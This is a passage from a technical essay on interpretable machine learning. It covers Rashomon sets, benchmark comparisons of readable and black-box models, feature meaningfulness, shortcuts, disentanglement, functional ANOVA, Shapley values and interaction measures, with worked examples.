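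An analyst who sees this gap will normally simplify the model. Semenova and colleagues used cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on cases left out of training, to choose the depth of CART trees and the number of trees in boosted models. As the noise increased, the chosen CART trees became shallower and the boosted models had fewer trees.

Allowing trees to be one level deeper adds some good trees but far more bad ones, so the Rashomon ratio falls. Semenova and colleagues prove this under assumptions including that some features are nearly useless and that every leaf of a good tree is right clearly more often than it is wrong. They also calculated ratios for 19 datasets, using trees one to seven levels deep on 14 of them and linear models with one to four features on six (one dataset evidently served for both). The ratio fell as the models became more complicated. By the argument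 about balls, an analyst who has moved to a simpler class with a high ratio may then find an even simpler model that is just as good.

Noise favours simple models most strongly when data are scarce, because both terms of the bound shrink as the sample size *n* grows. With ten million records, an analyst could fit a complicated model to very noisy outcomes without much overfitting, and would have less reason to simplify it.

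Noise also makes Rashomon sets larger more directly, by shrinking the differences between models. The classifier that is wrong 10 percent of the time is four points better than one that is wrong 14 percent of the time, so with a margin of three points, the second is outside the Rashomon set. Randomly flipping 20 percent of the labels changes their error rates to 26 and 28.4 percent, which brings the second classifier inside the set. This agrees with an experiment in which Semenova and colleagues flipped up to a quarter of the labels in 12 datasets, with 25 random draws at each noise level. On average, the number of good trees increased with the noise.

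Whether the extra models are really as good depends on where the noise comes from. If it comes from chance, such as whether a former prisoner finds work, the second classifier makes only 2.4 more mistakes per hundred people. If it comes from clerical errors, the second classifier still makes four more mistakes per hundred people about what actually happened, and some of them go undetected because the test data are faulty. Analysts who want to replace a complicated model with a simple one because the data are noisy should find out which kind of noise they have.

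Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that their argument rests more on experiments than on tight mathematical bounds. Their main results for classification also weight all mistakes equally. If the loss instead penalised confident mistakes very heavily, a single outlier could determine which models belong to the Rashomon set.

### Do simple models cost accuracy?

Rudin argues that the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity disappears if outcomes are noisy enough to produce a large Rashomon set and the simple models are flexible enough to approximate the complicated ones. Many researchers, however, take the trade-off for granted. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), for example, describes combining many trees as reducing interpretability but greatly improving performance.

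Rudin uses "simple" to mean models that fit on a sheet of paper, including additive models and optimised trees. Linear models are often too simple, because few risks rise in a straight line with age. Rudin's own experience supports the claim. From 2007, Rudin's team tried to predict fires and explosions in New York City's manholes, using records that went back to the 1880s. Complicated methods did no better than logistic regression, and power engineers who could read the regression helped to correct the data. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), had described a similar result to Breiman in 2001. Hoadley's readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connections.

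Rudin contrasts these problems with computer vision, where a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. When a complicated function determines the labels without noise, the Rashomon set can be tiny. Rudin and colleagues use this to explain why simplifying an existing black box usually reduces accuracy. The black box's outputs serve as noise-free labels, so the simple model has to reproduce every detail of them, which it wouldn't have to do if it were trained on the real, noisy outcomes. Low noise doesn't always rule out a simple model. Almost any method can recognise the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, because the classes are far apart.

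Rudin adds that neural networks have not made a dent in noisy problems "because they can't". Recent benchmarks do not support a claim that strong. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053. It rated the models by Elo, a chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss. With each kind of model tuned and its best versions averaged, two neural networks scored 1569 and 1552, ahead of LightGBM, a popular form of boosted trees, at 1532. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) scored 1292, and linear models scored 919.

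The gap of 240 points means LightGBM should beat the EBM about four times in five. With default settings the two were almost level, at 1206 and 1202, so LightGBM's lead came from tuning and averaging. Elo ratings depend on how often a model wins but not by how much. These are some of the results behind the ratings, for the tuned and averaged versions.

| Prediction | Measure | Linear | EBM | LightGBM |
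|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious debt problems | AUC | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Hospital readmission in diabetes | AUC | 0.648 | 0.665 | 0.672 |
| Customers leaving a bank | AUC | 0.773 | 0.864 | 0.867 |
| Attendance at a fitness class | AUC | 0.818 | 0.812 | 0.814 |
| Malware on Android phones | AUC | 0.981 | 0.985 | 0.986 |
| Type of astronomical object | Log loss | 0.139 | 0.081 | 0.073 |
| Activity of drug molecules | Typical error | 0.937 | 0.853 | 0.756 |

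AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so higher is better. For the last two measures, lower is better.

In the four examples about people's health, money and habits, the EBM is within 0.007 of LightGBM. The bank data also support Rudin's view that linear models make readable models as a group look worse than they are. The EBM's loss is 11 percent higher than LightGBM's for stars and galaxies, and its error is 13 percent higher for drug molecules. This contrast roughly fits the noise argument, since physical measurements tend to determine their labels more closely than a person's records determine their future. But Erickson and colleagues did not measure noise, and the drug dataset has more than a thousand features that may act in combination, which alone could explain that dataset's gap.

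Neural networks have improved further since then, mainly through tabular foundation models, which are trained in advance on a huge number of tables. Given the labelled rows of a new table, such a network can predict the missing labels without further training. In TabArena, the foundation model TabPFNv2 reached an AUC of 0.874 on the bank data, compared with 0.864 for the EBM. On data from a marketing campaign, it reached 0.919, compared with 0.906. Both are noisy problems about human behaviour. On the marketing data, the share of wrongly ordered pairs falls from 9.4 to 8.1 percent. A company might well pay for that improvement, although the scores also vary by about this much between test samples.

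*When trees still beat tabular foundation models* reports that newer foundation models had a win rate of about 83 percent across 189 classification tasks. A smaller comparison of 19 datasets, Kalelioğlu's *Tabular Models Benchmark* (2026), only partly supports Rudin's position. Logistic regression scored slightly higher than the boosted-tree program XGBoost, with an Elo rating of 554 against 527, but the best foundation model scored 1503. The EBM also remains behind boosted trees. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, which reproduces a later version of the TabArena leaderboard, puts it about 160 points behind LightGBM.

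Other evidence is more favourable to readable models. *BAM* (2026) finds that additive models with drastically simplified functions of feature pairs can match standard additive models and come close to those with unrestricted pairs. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) built a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, that keeps each feature's separate effect readable and has accuracy comparable to an ordinary transformer's. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* cites a comparison of additive models by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and readability. Its own experiments on 216 datasets can't test for that trade-off, because they compare readable models only with each other.

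The trade-off on noisy data therefore seems to be small, but it is not always zero, and foundation models may be making it larger. Most of the benchmark evidence also concerns EBMs, which can have hundreds of terms, so it is weak evidence about models small enough to fit on an index card. For a hospital or lender, the practical approach is to measure how well a black box does and then try to match it with a modern readable model, as Rudin and colleagues recommend. If the remaining difference in AUC is 0.002, there seems to be little reason to use the black box.

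### The simple model may be hard to find

A simple model can be hard to find even when there is reason to think one exists. Rudin and colleagues report that CART rarely finds a tree in the Rashomon set of sparse trees, even after many attempts on different samples of the data. Methods that explicitly optimise for sparsity do better, but *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* reports that they took significantly longer to train, which it calls an "interpretability tax".

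Finding every good model is harder still, but it lets people choose among them. Researchers have listed the 1,365 best sparse trees for COMPAS, a dataset on whether criminal defendants reoffend, and built a tool for browsing them. An expert can reject a tree that contradicts what is known about the subject and pick another that predicts equally well, without retraining. Having this choice can also help in the search for a fairer model. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) say in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* that computing such sets still takes immense memory and time, even for sparse trees. Their approximate method reduces both by orders of magnitude and regularly recovers almost the whole set.

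### Equally good models can give different reasons

A large Rashomon set makes it easier to find a readable model but harder to know how far to trust its explanation. On the FICO data, Rudin and colleagues shuffled the values of one feature at a time and measured how much each model's loss increased. Shuffling an outside agency's risk estimate increased the loss of boosted trees by 18 percent, but that of a two-layer additive model by only 1 percent. Shuffling the share of available credit that a person was using increased the loss of logistic regression by 23 percent but did not change the additive model's loss. Although the three models were about equally accurate, the main reason given to a rejected applicant could depend on which one the lender used.

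*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites work by Brunet and colleagues in which models with nearly identical accuracy differed even in whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. Readable models have the same problem. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) shows that additive models of bike-share demand can predict about equally well but have visibly different curves.

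In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) measured the disagreement in a harder task, identifying the object in a traffic scene that caused a car's action. They trained 100 boosted-tree models and selected 32 of 116 graph neural networks, which process objects and the relations between them. All the selected models scored within 5 percent of the best of their kind. They ranked each model's features with SHAP, which divides credit for a prediction among the features. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement, agreement averaged 0.32 among the boosted trees and 0.07 among the graph networks. Counting only correct predictions raised these figures to 0.40 and 0.14.

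These numbers probably overstate the disagreement, because they compare rankings of more than forty features, many of which may hardly matter. The models agreed more on which features were among the most influential. Spieker and colleagues suggest that ambiguous explanations are inherent in the problem, but if that were the only cause, the two kinds of model should have disagreed to a similar extent.

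Each of these explanations can accurately describe its own model without stating a fact about borrowers or traffic. A lender can truthfully say that its model rejected someone for using too much credit, but it should not suggest that this is the only reason the data support.

### Do the features mean anything to people?

*The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) argues that even simple models are "only as interpretable as their features". One of its cases is a model that helps social workers decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. The model produces a risk score from 1 to 20 using lasso regression, a weighted sum in which training sets many of the weights to zero. It has more than 400 input features, which people created by hand and described in ordinary English.

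Zytek and colleagues showed the social workers how much each feature contributed to the score. Most of the confusion and distrust came from the features rather than from the model or the type of explanation. Some features had confusing descriptions, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Others, such as whether the family received food aid, seemed to have nothing to do with abuse. One expert objected that the model treated two parents' missing dates of birth as a sign of lower risk, and could not see why that would protect a child.

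Better wording solves only part of this problem. The social workers preferred "the child has no siblings" to "the child has siblings: FALSE", and software can make that change without changing the model. Rewording would not help with the missing birth dates, because everyone understood the words but the feature had no intelligible connection to the outcome. Zytek and colleagues distinguish *understandable* features, which refer to real things people can reason about, from *meaningful* features, which users have reason to think are related to the outcome. The logarithm of humidity might be meaningful to a weather forecaster without being easy to reason about, while a missing birth date is understandable but not meaningful.

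People's needs also depend on their work. Security analysts looking for infected computers found the original network logs more useful than the features computed from them. Surgeons wanted to see a patient's pulse over time as well as its average. Satellite engineers needed to know which values were real measurements and which software had filled in.

Some of the proposed remedies could make an explanation less accurate. Zytek and colleagues suggest adding up referrals for physical, sexual and emotional abuse to avoid overloading social workers with numbers. If the model gives the three kinds different weights, a single total hides that difference. Adding up their contributions to the score would be safer, because the sum would still be correct. The proposals are based on experience in five fields, and there is little research to test them against. Only one of the 106 papers on interpretable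 features that Zytek and colleagues reviewed had run a user study that directly measured how interpretable features were.

### Patterns that predict for the wrong reasons

A simple, easily understood pattern can predict accurately in one dataset and fail in data from other sources. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examines neural networks that appeared to detect COVID-19 very accurately in chest X-rays. In the training data, the images of infected and uninfected patients came largely from different sources, so anything that identified the source also predicted the diagnosis. The networks relied partly on text markers on the images and on how patients were positioned, and their performance fell sharply on X-rays from other hospitals.

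Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut. The noise argument does not protect against shortcuts, because a simple model that relies on one would score very well on a test set with the same flaw. A readable model can make a shortcut easier to spot. A radiologist who saw the rule "if the marker is in this style, predict COVID-19" would reject it immediately, whereas DeGrave and colleagues needed explanation methods and outside test data to discover what the networks were doing.

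Other patterns remain predictive on new data but mean nothing to people. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) studied adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people hardly notice, but enough that a network misclassifies them. They altered pictures so that a network mistook, say, a dog for a cat, and then labelled the altered picture "cat". To a person, the resulting training set looked full of wrong labels. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures classified unaltered photographs far better than chance. The slight changes must therefore contain patterns that help to distinguish cats from dogs. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns *non-robust features* because they are highly predictive but tiny deliberate changes can reverse them.

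They describe these features as incomprehensible to humans, which may be slightly too strong. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed the label a computer would give to adversarial images. For most images, they guessed correctly more often than they would have by chance. But choosing between a few labels is much easier than describing the pattern that produced one, so the result doesn't show that people could explain the network's decision.

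To make a model explainable by allowing only patterns that people can recognise, a developer has to discard non-robust features, even though they help predict the label. On image data, this could reduce accuracy even with no limit on the number of terms in the model.

### Can a network find meaningful features by itself?

Pixels make poor features for an explanation, so researchers have tried to get networks to discover better ones from unlabelled images. They hope that a few underlying factors, such as an object's size, colour and position, generate the images, and that a network can learn a *disentangled* representation, which has one variable for each factor. An additive model or a small tree could then use these variables much as it uses age or BMI.

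Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that this is impossible without assumptions about both the models and the data. A small example shows why. Suppose that a computer draws squares that differ only in size and brightness. It sets these with two independent numbers, *a* and *b*, which each follow a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Now define

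*u* = (*a* + *b*)/√2 and *v* = (*a* − *b*)/√2.

These two numbers are also independent, and each also follows a standard normal distribution. A second program could draw *u* and *v* at random, calculate *a* = (*u* + *v*)/√2 and *b* = (*u* − *v*)/√2, and produce the same squares with the same frequencies. In the second program, however, increasing *u* makes a square both larger and brighter. No number of unlabelled pictures is enough to determine whether *a* and *b* or *u* and *v* are the true factors, because both descriptions fit every possible dataset equally well. People would prefer *a* and *b*, but not because of anything in the pictures.

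The theorem extends this from normally distributed factors to independent factors in general. One can stretch each factor until it follows a normal distribution, mix the factors as above and then undo the stretching. Suitable assumptions can make the problem solvable. If the picture were a weighted sum of the factors, and the factors did *not* follow normal distributions, an algorithm could recover the factors, though not their order or scale. This combines an assumption about the model (the weighted sum) with one about the data (the shape of the distributions).

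The result resembles the Rashomon effect without noise, since infinitely many representations fit the data equally well. Locatello and colleagues also tested existing methods, which produced the mathematical properties that their training objectives rewarded. But without labels, the researchers could not tell which trained models were well disentangled. Greater disentanglement also did not seem to reduce the number of examples needed to learn a later task.

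Their longer study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), found that measures of disentanglement do not always agree, so a good score depends partly on which measure a researcher chooses. It recommends that researchers state their assumptions and any supervision they use. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020), Locatello and a different group of colleagues showed that a little supervision can be enough. Under certain conditions, a network can learn disentangled variables from pairs of images that share some of their factors. Training requires knowing how many factors differ between the two images, but not which ones. A person still has to inspect the resulting variables and name them.

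## How do combinations of features make a prediction easy or hard to explain?

A model can be hard to explain even when each of its features has a clear meaning, because the features can combine in so many ways. Ten features have ten separate effects, but they also form 45 pairs, 120 triples and larger groups, for 1,023 possible terms in all. People can follow the model if nearly all of those terms are close to zero. Researchers check this by splitting each prediction into parts that belong to single features and parts that belong to combinations.

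### Separating main effects from interactions

The standard way to do this is the functional ANOVA (short for "analysis of variance"), which writes a model's output as

*f*(*x*) = *f*₀ + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) + …

The constant *f*₀ is the average prediction. Each main effect *f*ᵢ depends on one feature, each *f*ᵢⱼ on a pair, and so on up to a term that depends on all the features. If the features are independent, every term can be calculated from averages. A main effect is the average prediction over all the other features, with its own feature held fixed, minus *f*₀. A pair's term is the average prediction over the remaining features, with both of its features held fixed, minus *f*₀ and the two main effects.

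Suppose a model predicts the length of a bus journey in minutes as

*f* = 10 + 4*a* + 2*b* + 6*ab*,

where *a* is 1 if it is raining and *b* is 1 in rush hour. Half of all journeys take place in the rain and half in rush hour, independently of each other. The average prediction is 14.5 minutes. Rainy journeys average 18 minutes, so the main effect of rain is +3.5. Rush-hour journeys average 17, so the main effect of rush hour is +2.5. For a rainy rush-hour journey, these numbers add up to 20.5 minutes, but the model predicts 22. The missing 1.5 minutes are the interaction.

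| Journey | Prediction | Average | Rain | Rush hour | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, off-peak | 10 | 14.5 | −3.5 | −2.5 | +1.5 |
| Rainy, off-peak | 14 | 14.5 | +3.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 |
| Dry, rush hour | 12 | 14.5 | −3.5 | +2.5 | −1.5 |
| Rainy, rush hour | 22 | 14.5 | +3.5 | +2.5 | +1.5 |

When the features are independent, the terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add. Rain contributes 3.5² = 12.25, rush hour 6.25 and the interaction 2.25, for a total of 20.75. The interaction accounts for about 11 percent of the variance in the predictions.

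The interaction is only 1.5 minutes, although the formula contains the number 6, because the functional ANOVA uses the average journey as its baseline instead of a dry off-peak journey. Its main effects therefore include most of the extra delay. Rain adds 4 minutes off-peak and 10 in rush hour, an average of 7, which is the difference between the main effects of −3.5 for dry weather and +3.5 for rain.

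The size of the interaction therefore depends on the data as well as the formula. If 90 percent of journeys took place in the rain and 90 percent in rush hour, with rain and rush hour still independent, the interaction's share of the variance would fall from 11 to 2 percent. Whether features interact can also depend on the scale of the output. In PREDICT, smoking and diabetes interact when risk is measured in percentage points but not on the logarithmic scale.

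### When features occur together

Now suppose that it rains in every rush hour and at no other time, so that *a* always equals *b*. The data contain only journeys of 10 and 22 minutes. The original formula fits them perfectly, but so do 10 + 12*a*, 10 + 12*b* and 10 + 12*ab*. No amount of data like this can show whether the delay comes from rain, rush hour or their combination. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with two perfectly correlated yes/no features, and describes the choice between such explanations as arbitrary.

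Ferrere and colleagues also consider two features that are never both 1. If it never rained in rush hour, 10 + 4*a* + 2*b* would fit every journey, and the extra six minutes would never appear. They prefer this version because it needs only main effects. This convention is sensible, but it can't rule out an interaction that nobody has had the chance to observe.

An analyst could still enter a rainy rush hour into the trained model and get a prediction. The prediction would accurately show how the model behaves, but the training data contained no such journey to check it against. Oh argues that an explanation's purpose determines whether it should be true to the model or true to the data. Someone auditing software may want to know how it handles strange inputs, while a transport planner probably does not.

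In most datasets, features are partly correlated. Suppose that 40 percent of journeys are both rainy and in rush hour, 40 percent are neither, 10 percent are only rainy, and 10 percent are only in rush hour. Rainy journeys now average 20.4 minutes, partly because most of them take place in rush hour. Simple averaging would therefore count some of the effect of rush hour as an effect of rain.

The generalized functional ANOVA avoids this by requiring *hierarchical orthogonality*, which means that each interaction must be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller set of its own features. In this example, the interaction must average zero separately among rainy, dry, rush-hour and off-peak journeys. Because matched journeys are four times as common as mixed ones, the interaction must be four times as large on mixed journeys and have the opposite sign. Solving the equations gives an average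 of 15.4 minutes, the same main effects as before (±3.5 and ±2.5), and an interaction of +0.6 on matched journeys and −2.4 on mixed ones.

The variance no longer divides fully between rain and rush hour. They contribute 12.25 and 6.25 separately, but their tendency to coincide contributes another 10.5, which belongs to neither alone. The interaction adds only 1.44. As mixed journeys, those with only rain or only rush hour, become rarer, the interaction's share of the variance shrinks towards zero. If there are no mixed journeys, the data determine only the sum of the two main effects.

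Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) work out the decomposition for continuous features in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*. They require the features to fill a box, with a probability density that stays between two positive bounds throughout, so every combination of values must be possible. Under this condition, each model has exactly one decomposition, and they prove that it can be built from explicit pieces. Each piece is a product of polynomials, one for each feature involved, divided by the joint density of those features. Averaging a piece over the data multiplies it by this density, which cancels the division and leaves polynomials that average to zero. The bus example has the same structure, since each interaction value is ±0.24 divided by the probability of that kind of journey.

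This turns the decomposition into a regression problem, because an analyst only needs to estimate how much of each piece the model contains. But real data can easily violate the condition. In the Californian house data, for example, part of the box formed by latitude and longitude lies in the Pacific Ocean. Ferrere and colleagues raise very low estimated densities to a minimum value, which keeps the calculation stable, but the proof does not cover regions that are actually empty.

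### How much do main effects and pairs capture?

Ferrere and colleagues tested their decomposition on six real datasets, using either main effects alone or main effects plus pairwise interactions. They measured R², which here is the share of the variation in a model's predictions that those terms reproduce. It does not measure how well the model predicts real outcomes.

| Dataset | Features | Boosted trees | Neural network |
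|---|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing | 8 | 0.92 (with pairs) | 0.91 (with pairs) |
| Californian house prices | 8 | 0.86 (with pairs) | 0.88 (main effects) |
| Census income | 14 | 0.91 (main effects) | 0.94 (main effects) |
| Electrical grid stability | 12 | 0.89 (with pairs) | 0.95 (with pairs) |
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.85 (with pairs) | 0.99 (with pairs) |
| Superconductors | 81 | 0.86 (main effects) | 0.89 (main effects) |

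Simple terms therefore capture most of what these unrestricted models do. Some of the missing 1 to 15 percent comes from the method's own errors rather than from complicated interactions. A neural additive model has only main effects, yet Ferrere and colleagues recovered only 94 percent of the variation when they applied the method to one for Californian house prices. They recovered 89 percent for an explainable boosting machine, which has only main effects and pairwise interactions. They recovered 86 percent for the boosted trees on the same data, so interactions of three or more features may hardly matter there.

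Other datasets are much less additive. Ferrere and colleagues, in their work on categorical features, found that main effects reproduced almost all the variation in a model that classifies mushrooms, but only 45 percent for a model of the board game Connect Four and 0.3 percent for a neural network that classifies poker hands. The poker data list the rank and suit of five cards. A single card carries almost no information about the hand, because a pair or a flush depends on how the cards match.

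Poker hands are nevertheless easy to explain. Anyone can understand "two cards of the same rank". If the dataset had a column for the largest number of matching ranks, much of the interaction would become a main effect. Interactions therefore depend on which features the dataset includes. A model with strong interactions may be inherently complicated, or its designers may have left out the feature people use to think about the problem.

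How easily a combination of features can be explained also depends on the model's architecture. A decision tree shows an interaction, such as the one between smoking and obesity, more plainly than a weighted sum does, but the tree can be much larger when features act separately. If ten yes/no features each add a different amount, a weighted sum needs ten coefficients and a constant, while an exact tree may need 1,024 leaves.

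### How Shapley values divide an interaction

Many explanation tools give each feature a single number. The most widely used is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and is the basis of the SHAP software. A feature's Shapley value is its contribution to the prediction when a case's features are revealed one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

For the rainy rush-hour journey, the expected prediction is 14.5 minutes before any feature is known. Revealing the rain first raises it to 18, a contribution of 3.5, and revealing the rush hour next raises it to 22, a contribution of 4. In the opposite order, the rush hour raises it to 17, a contribution of 2.5, and the rain then raises it to 22, a contribution of 5. Each feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders, which is 4.25 minutes for rain and 3.25 for rush hour. The two values add up to 7.5 minutes,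 the difference between the prediction for this journey and the average prediction.

With *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* of other features and *v*(*S*) is the expected prediction once the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. If the features are independent, the same value comes directly from the functional ANOVA. Each feature receives its own main effect, half of every pair it belongs to, a third of every triple and so on. Rain gets 3.5 + 1.5/2, and rush hour gets 2.5 + 1.5/2.

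A reader who sees only the Shapley values, 4.25 and 3.25, can't tell that an interaction exists. The model 7 + 8.5*a* + 6.5*b* has no interaction, yet it has the same Shapley values as the original, the same average prediction (14.5) and the same prediction for this journey (22 minutes). If the rain stopped, however, the original would predict 12 minutes and the additive model 13.5.

Enouen and Liu describe SHAP and additive models as duals. If the features are independent and the model is additive, a feature's Shapley value is the height of its curve above or below the curve's average, so plotting the values for many people reproduces the curve. Shapley values can therefore explain such a model completely. In a model with interactions, people with the same value of a feature can have different Shapley values for it, so the points scatter instead of forming a curve. The scatter suggests that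 the feature interacts with others, but it does not show which ones.

### Measuring interactions directly

*Friedman's H-statistic* measures how strongly two features interact across a whole dataset. It starts from partial dependence, which is the average prediction when an analyst sets a feature to a chosen value in every row and leaves the other columns alone. The analyst calculates this for each feature separately and for the pair, then subtracts the average from all three. The squared statistic is

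*H*² = Σ (*PD*ₐᵦ − *PD*ₐ − *PD*ᵦ)² / Σ (*PD*ₐᵦ)²,

where *a* and *b* are the two features and the sums run over the data. A value of 0 means that the two effects simply add up, and 1 means that the pair has only a joint effect. For the original bus model, *H*² is 2.25/20.75, or 0.11.

The denominator covers only the pair, not the whole model. If strikes independently added 100 minutes to half of all journeys, *H*² for rain and rush hour would still be 0.11, though their interaction would account for less than 0.1 percent of the variance. This can make trivial interactions look important, which may explain a weakness that Oh found in tests with known interactions. The H-statistic ranked the right pairs first when applied to the true functions and to random forests, but only 54 percent of its top pairs were correct for boosted trees and 15 percent for neural networks. Fitted models often contain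 tiny accidental interactions between irrelevant features, and dividing by a tiny joint effect can produce a large ratio.

*Shapley interaction indices* measure interactions in one prediction. With two features, the calculation is

*v*({*a*, *b*}) − *v*({*a*}) − *v*({*b*}) + *v*(∅),

which for the rainy rush-hour journey is 22 − 18 − 17 + 14.5, or 1.5 minutes. With more features, the index averages this difference over sets of the other features. Several versions exist, including SHAP interaction values, Faith-Shap and k-SII, and they differ in how they distribute interactions among larger groups. They would all distinguish the original bus model from its additive twin.

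Any of these measures can miss that two features carry the same information. *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (Shamail and McWhite, 2025) describes an experiment in which the outcome equals one feature, and a second feature is the cube of the first plus noise. SHAP interaction values missed the relationship between the two features. This is reasonable if the aim is to describe a model that adds up its features' effects, but someone deciding which data to collect would want to know that either feature would be enough.

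Shamail and McWhite's alternative adds features to a model in random order and records how much each one reduces the error. If two features are redundant, only the first one added reduces the error much. If the outcome depends on their product, neither reduces it much until both have been added. The method summarises this pattern in a score for each pair, from −1 for perfect synergy to +1 for perfect redundancy. When an outcome was the product of three features, each pair scored about −0.7, although no pair was enough to predict the outcome. Shamail and McWhite tested the method only on synthetic data.

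### The same interaction can have opposite meanings

An interaction index measures the size and sign of a joint effect, but doesn't show the logic behind it. Oh illustrates this with an OR rule, which outputs 1 if at least one of two inputs is 1, and an AND rule, which outputs 1 only if both are. Each input is 1 half the time. The comparison is between the first input under OR when both inputs are 1 and the first input under AND when only the first is 1.

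| | OR, inputs 1 and 1 | AND, inputs 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 0 |
| Effect of the first input on its own | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Effect of the first input in context | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Effect of the second input on its own | +0.25 | −0.25 |

In both cases, the interaction is −0.25 and the first input's Shapley value is 0.125, but the practical implications are opposite. If a lender approves people who have either a high income or a guarantor, someone with both can lose one and still be approved. If the lender instead requires a high income and no missed payments, a high income doesn't help someone with a missed payment until they resolve it.

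To tell such cases apart, Oh compares the person whose prediction is being explained with many randomly chosen people. The *standalone* effect of a feature is the average change in a random person's prediction when they receive this person's value for it. The *in-context* effect is the average difference between this person's prediction and what it would be with a random person's value for the feature. The interaction is the in-context effect minus the standalone effect. Oh also calculates the effect of giving the random person all of this person's other features, which separates OR from AND.

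The method uses these numbers to assign one of six labels. An effect counts as relevant if it exceeds a threshold, by default a tenth of the standard deviation of the model's output. The method applies the rules in the order shown and uses the first that fits.

| Label | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Neither the standalone nor the in-context effect is relevant | A feature the model ignores |
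| Standalone | The two effects are nearly the same | Any relevant feature in an additive model |
| Reversed | Both effects are relevant but have opposite signs | *x*₁ in 2*x*₁ − 3*x*₁*x*₂, when *x*₂ is 0.9 |
| Amplified | The in-context effect is larger | An input to AND, when both are 1 |
| Redundant | The in-context effect is smaller, and the other features alone reproduce at least half of the loss | An input to OR, when both are 1 |
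| Gated | The in-context effect is smaller, and the other features do not make up for it | The first input to AND, when only it is 1 |

In the reversed example, *x*₂ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Raising *x*₁ by one unit increases the prediction by 0.5 on average but decreases it by 0.7 when *x*₂ is 0.9.

In the original bus model, the standalone effect of rain is 3.5 minutes. In rush hour, its in-context effect is 5 minutes, so rain is amplified. Off-peak, its in-context effect is 2 minutes, so rain is gated. "Gated" can be slightly misleading, because it suggests that off-peak rain has no effect. With only two features, the Shapley value is halfway between the standalone and in-context effects, so it can't show how far apart they are.

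### Smoking and weight in the insurance model

In Oh's random forest for the insurance data, most of the effect of smoking is standalone, averaging about $18,800 among smokers. The interaction changes sign at a BMI of 30, adding about $7,200 for obese smokers and subtracting about $8,800 for the others. The in-context effect is therefore about $26,000 for obese smokers and $10,000 for other smokers.

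These in-context effects are smaller than the raw differences between smokers and non-smokers, which are $32,715 for obese people and $13,386 for others, because the in-context effect compares a smoker with a random member of the dataset, and about one in five members also smoke. Multiplying the raw differences by 0.8, the approximate share of non-smokers, gives roughly $26,200 and $10,700, so the forest has learned approximately the pattern in the data.

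In a separate run, all five obese smokers received the label "amplified". So few cases can't establish how reliable the label is for insurance customers in general. The pattern itself is clearer, because the interaction between smoking and BMI averaged $3,464 in size, nearly four times the next strongest interaction, between age and number of children.

An earlier version of the method estimated the standalone effect of smoking as near zero. Under its rule, a feature had a standalone effect only if that feature alone could match the accuracy of the full model. Oh now calls the result an artefact of that rule. The description "acts only in combination" depended on a definition that few readers of the explanation would have seen, even though it sounds like a finding about the model.

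### What the labels add

To test whether the labels add anything to SHAP, Oh looked for pairs of entries, each being one feature in one prediction, whose SHAP values had the same sign and differed by at most 10 percent. The labels differed in 45 percent of these pairs for insurance, 51 percent for both wine quality and bike sharing, and 57 percent for Californian house prices. In two wines, for example, alcohol had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175, but it acted alone in one prediction and was amplified by other features in the other.

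These percentages cover only the 812 of 3,360 entries that had a label other than "inactive" and a confidence of at least 80 percent. They do not mean that half of all SHAP explanations mislead people. In a more direct test, a classifier guessed the label from the SHAP value alone. It was right 37 percent of the time, whereas always guessing the most common label would have been right 47 percent.

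Interactions look much larger in Oh's results than in those of Ferrere and colleagues. Across six datasets, Oh attributes 42 to 79 percent of the explained effect to interactions, even though main effects and pairwise interactions reproduce most of the variance in similar models. Part of the difference comes from the measures. Oh averages the absolute size of the interaction separately for each comparison with a random person, so positive and negative values can't cancel, and counts each pair's interaction twice, once for each feature. In the original bus model, interactions are 11 percent of the variance but a third of the explained effect by Oh's measure, so a claim that a model is "mostly interactions" means little unless the measure is given.

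Oh's method is worse than existing indices at some tasks:

- **Finding interacting pairs.** In fitted models, 86 to 91 percent of its top-ranked pairs really interacted, compared with 94 to 95 percent for k-SII. With 10 to 200 features, it also found a smaller share of the true pairs than k-SII or TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for trees.
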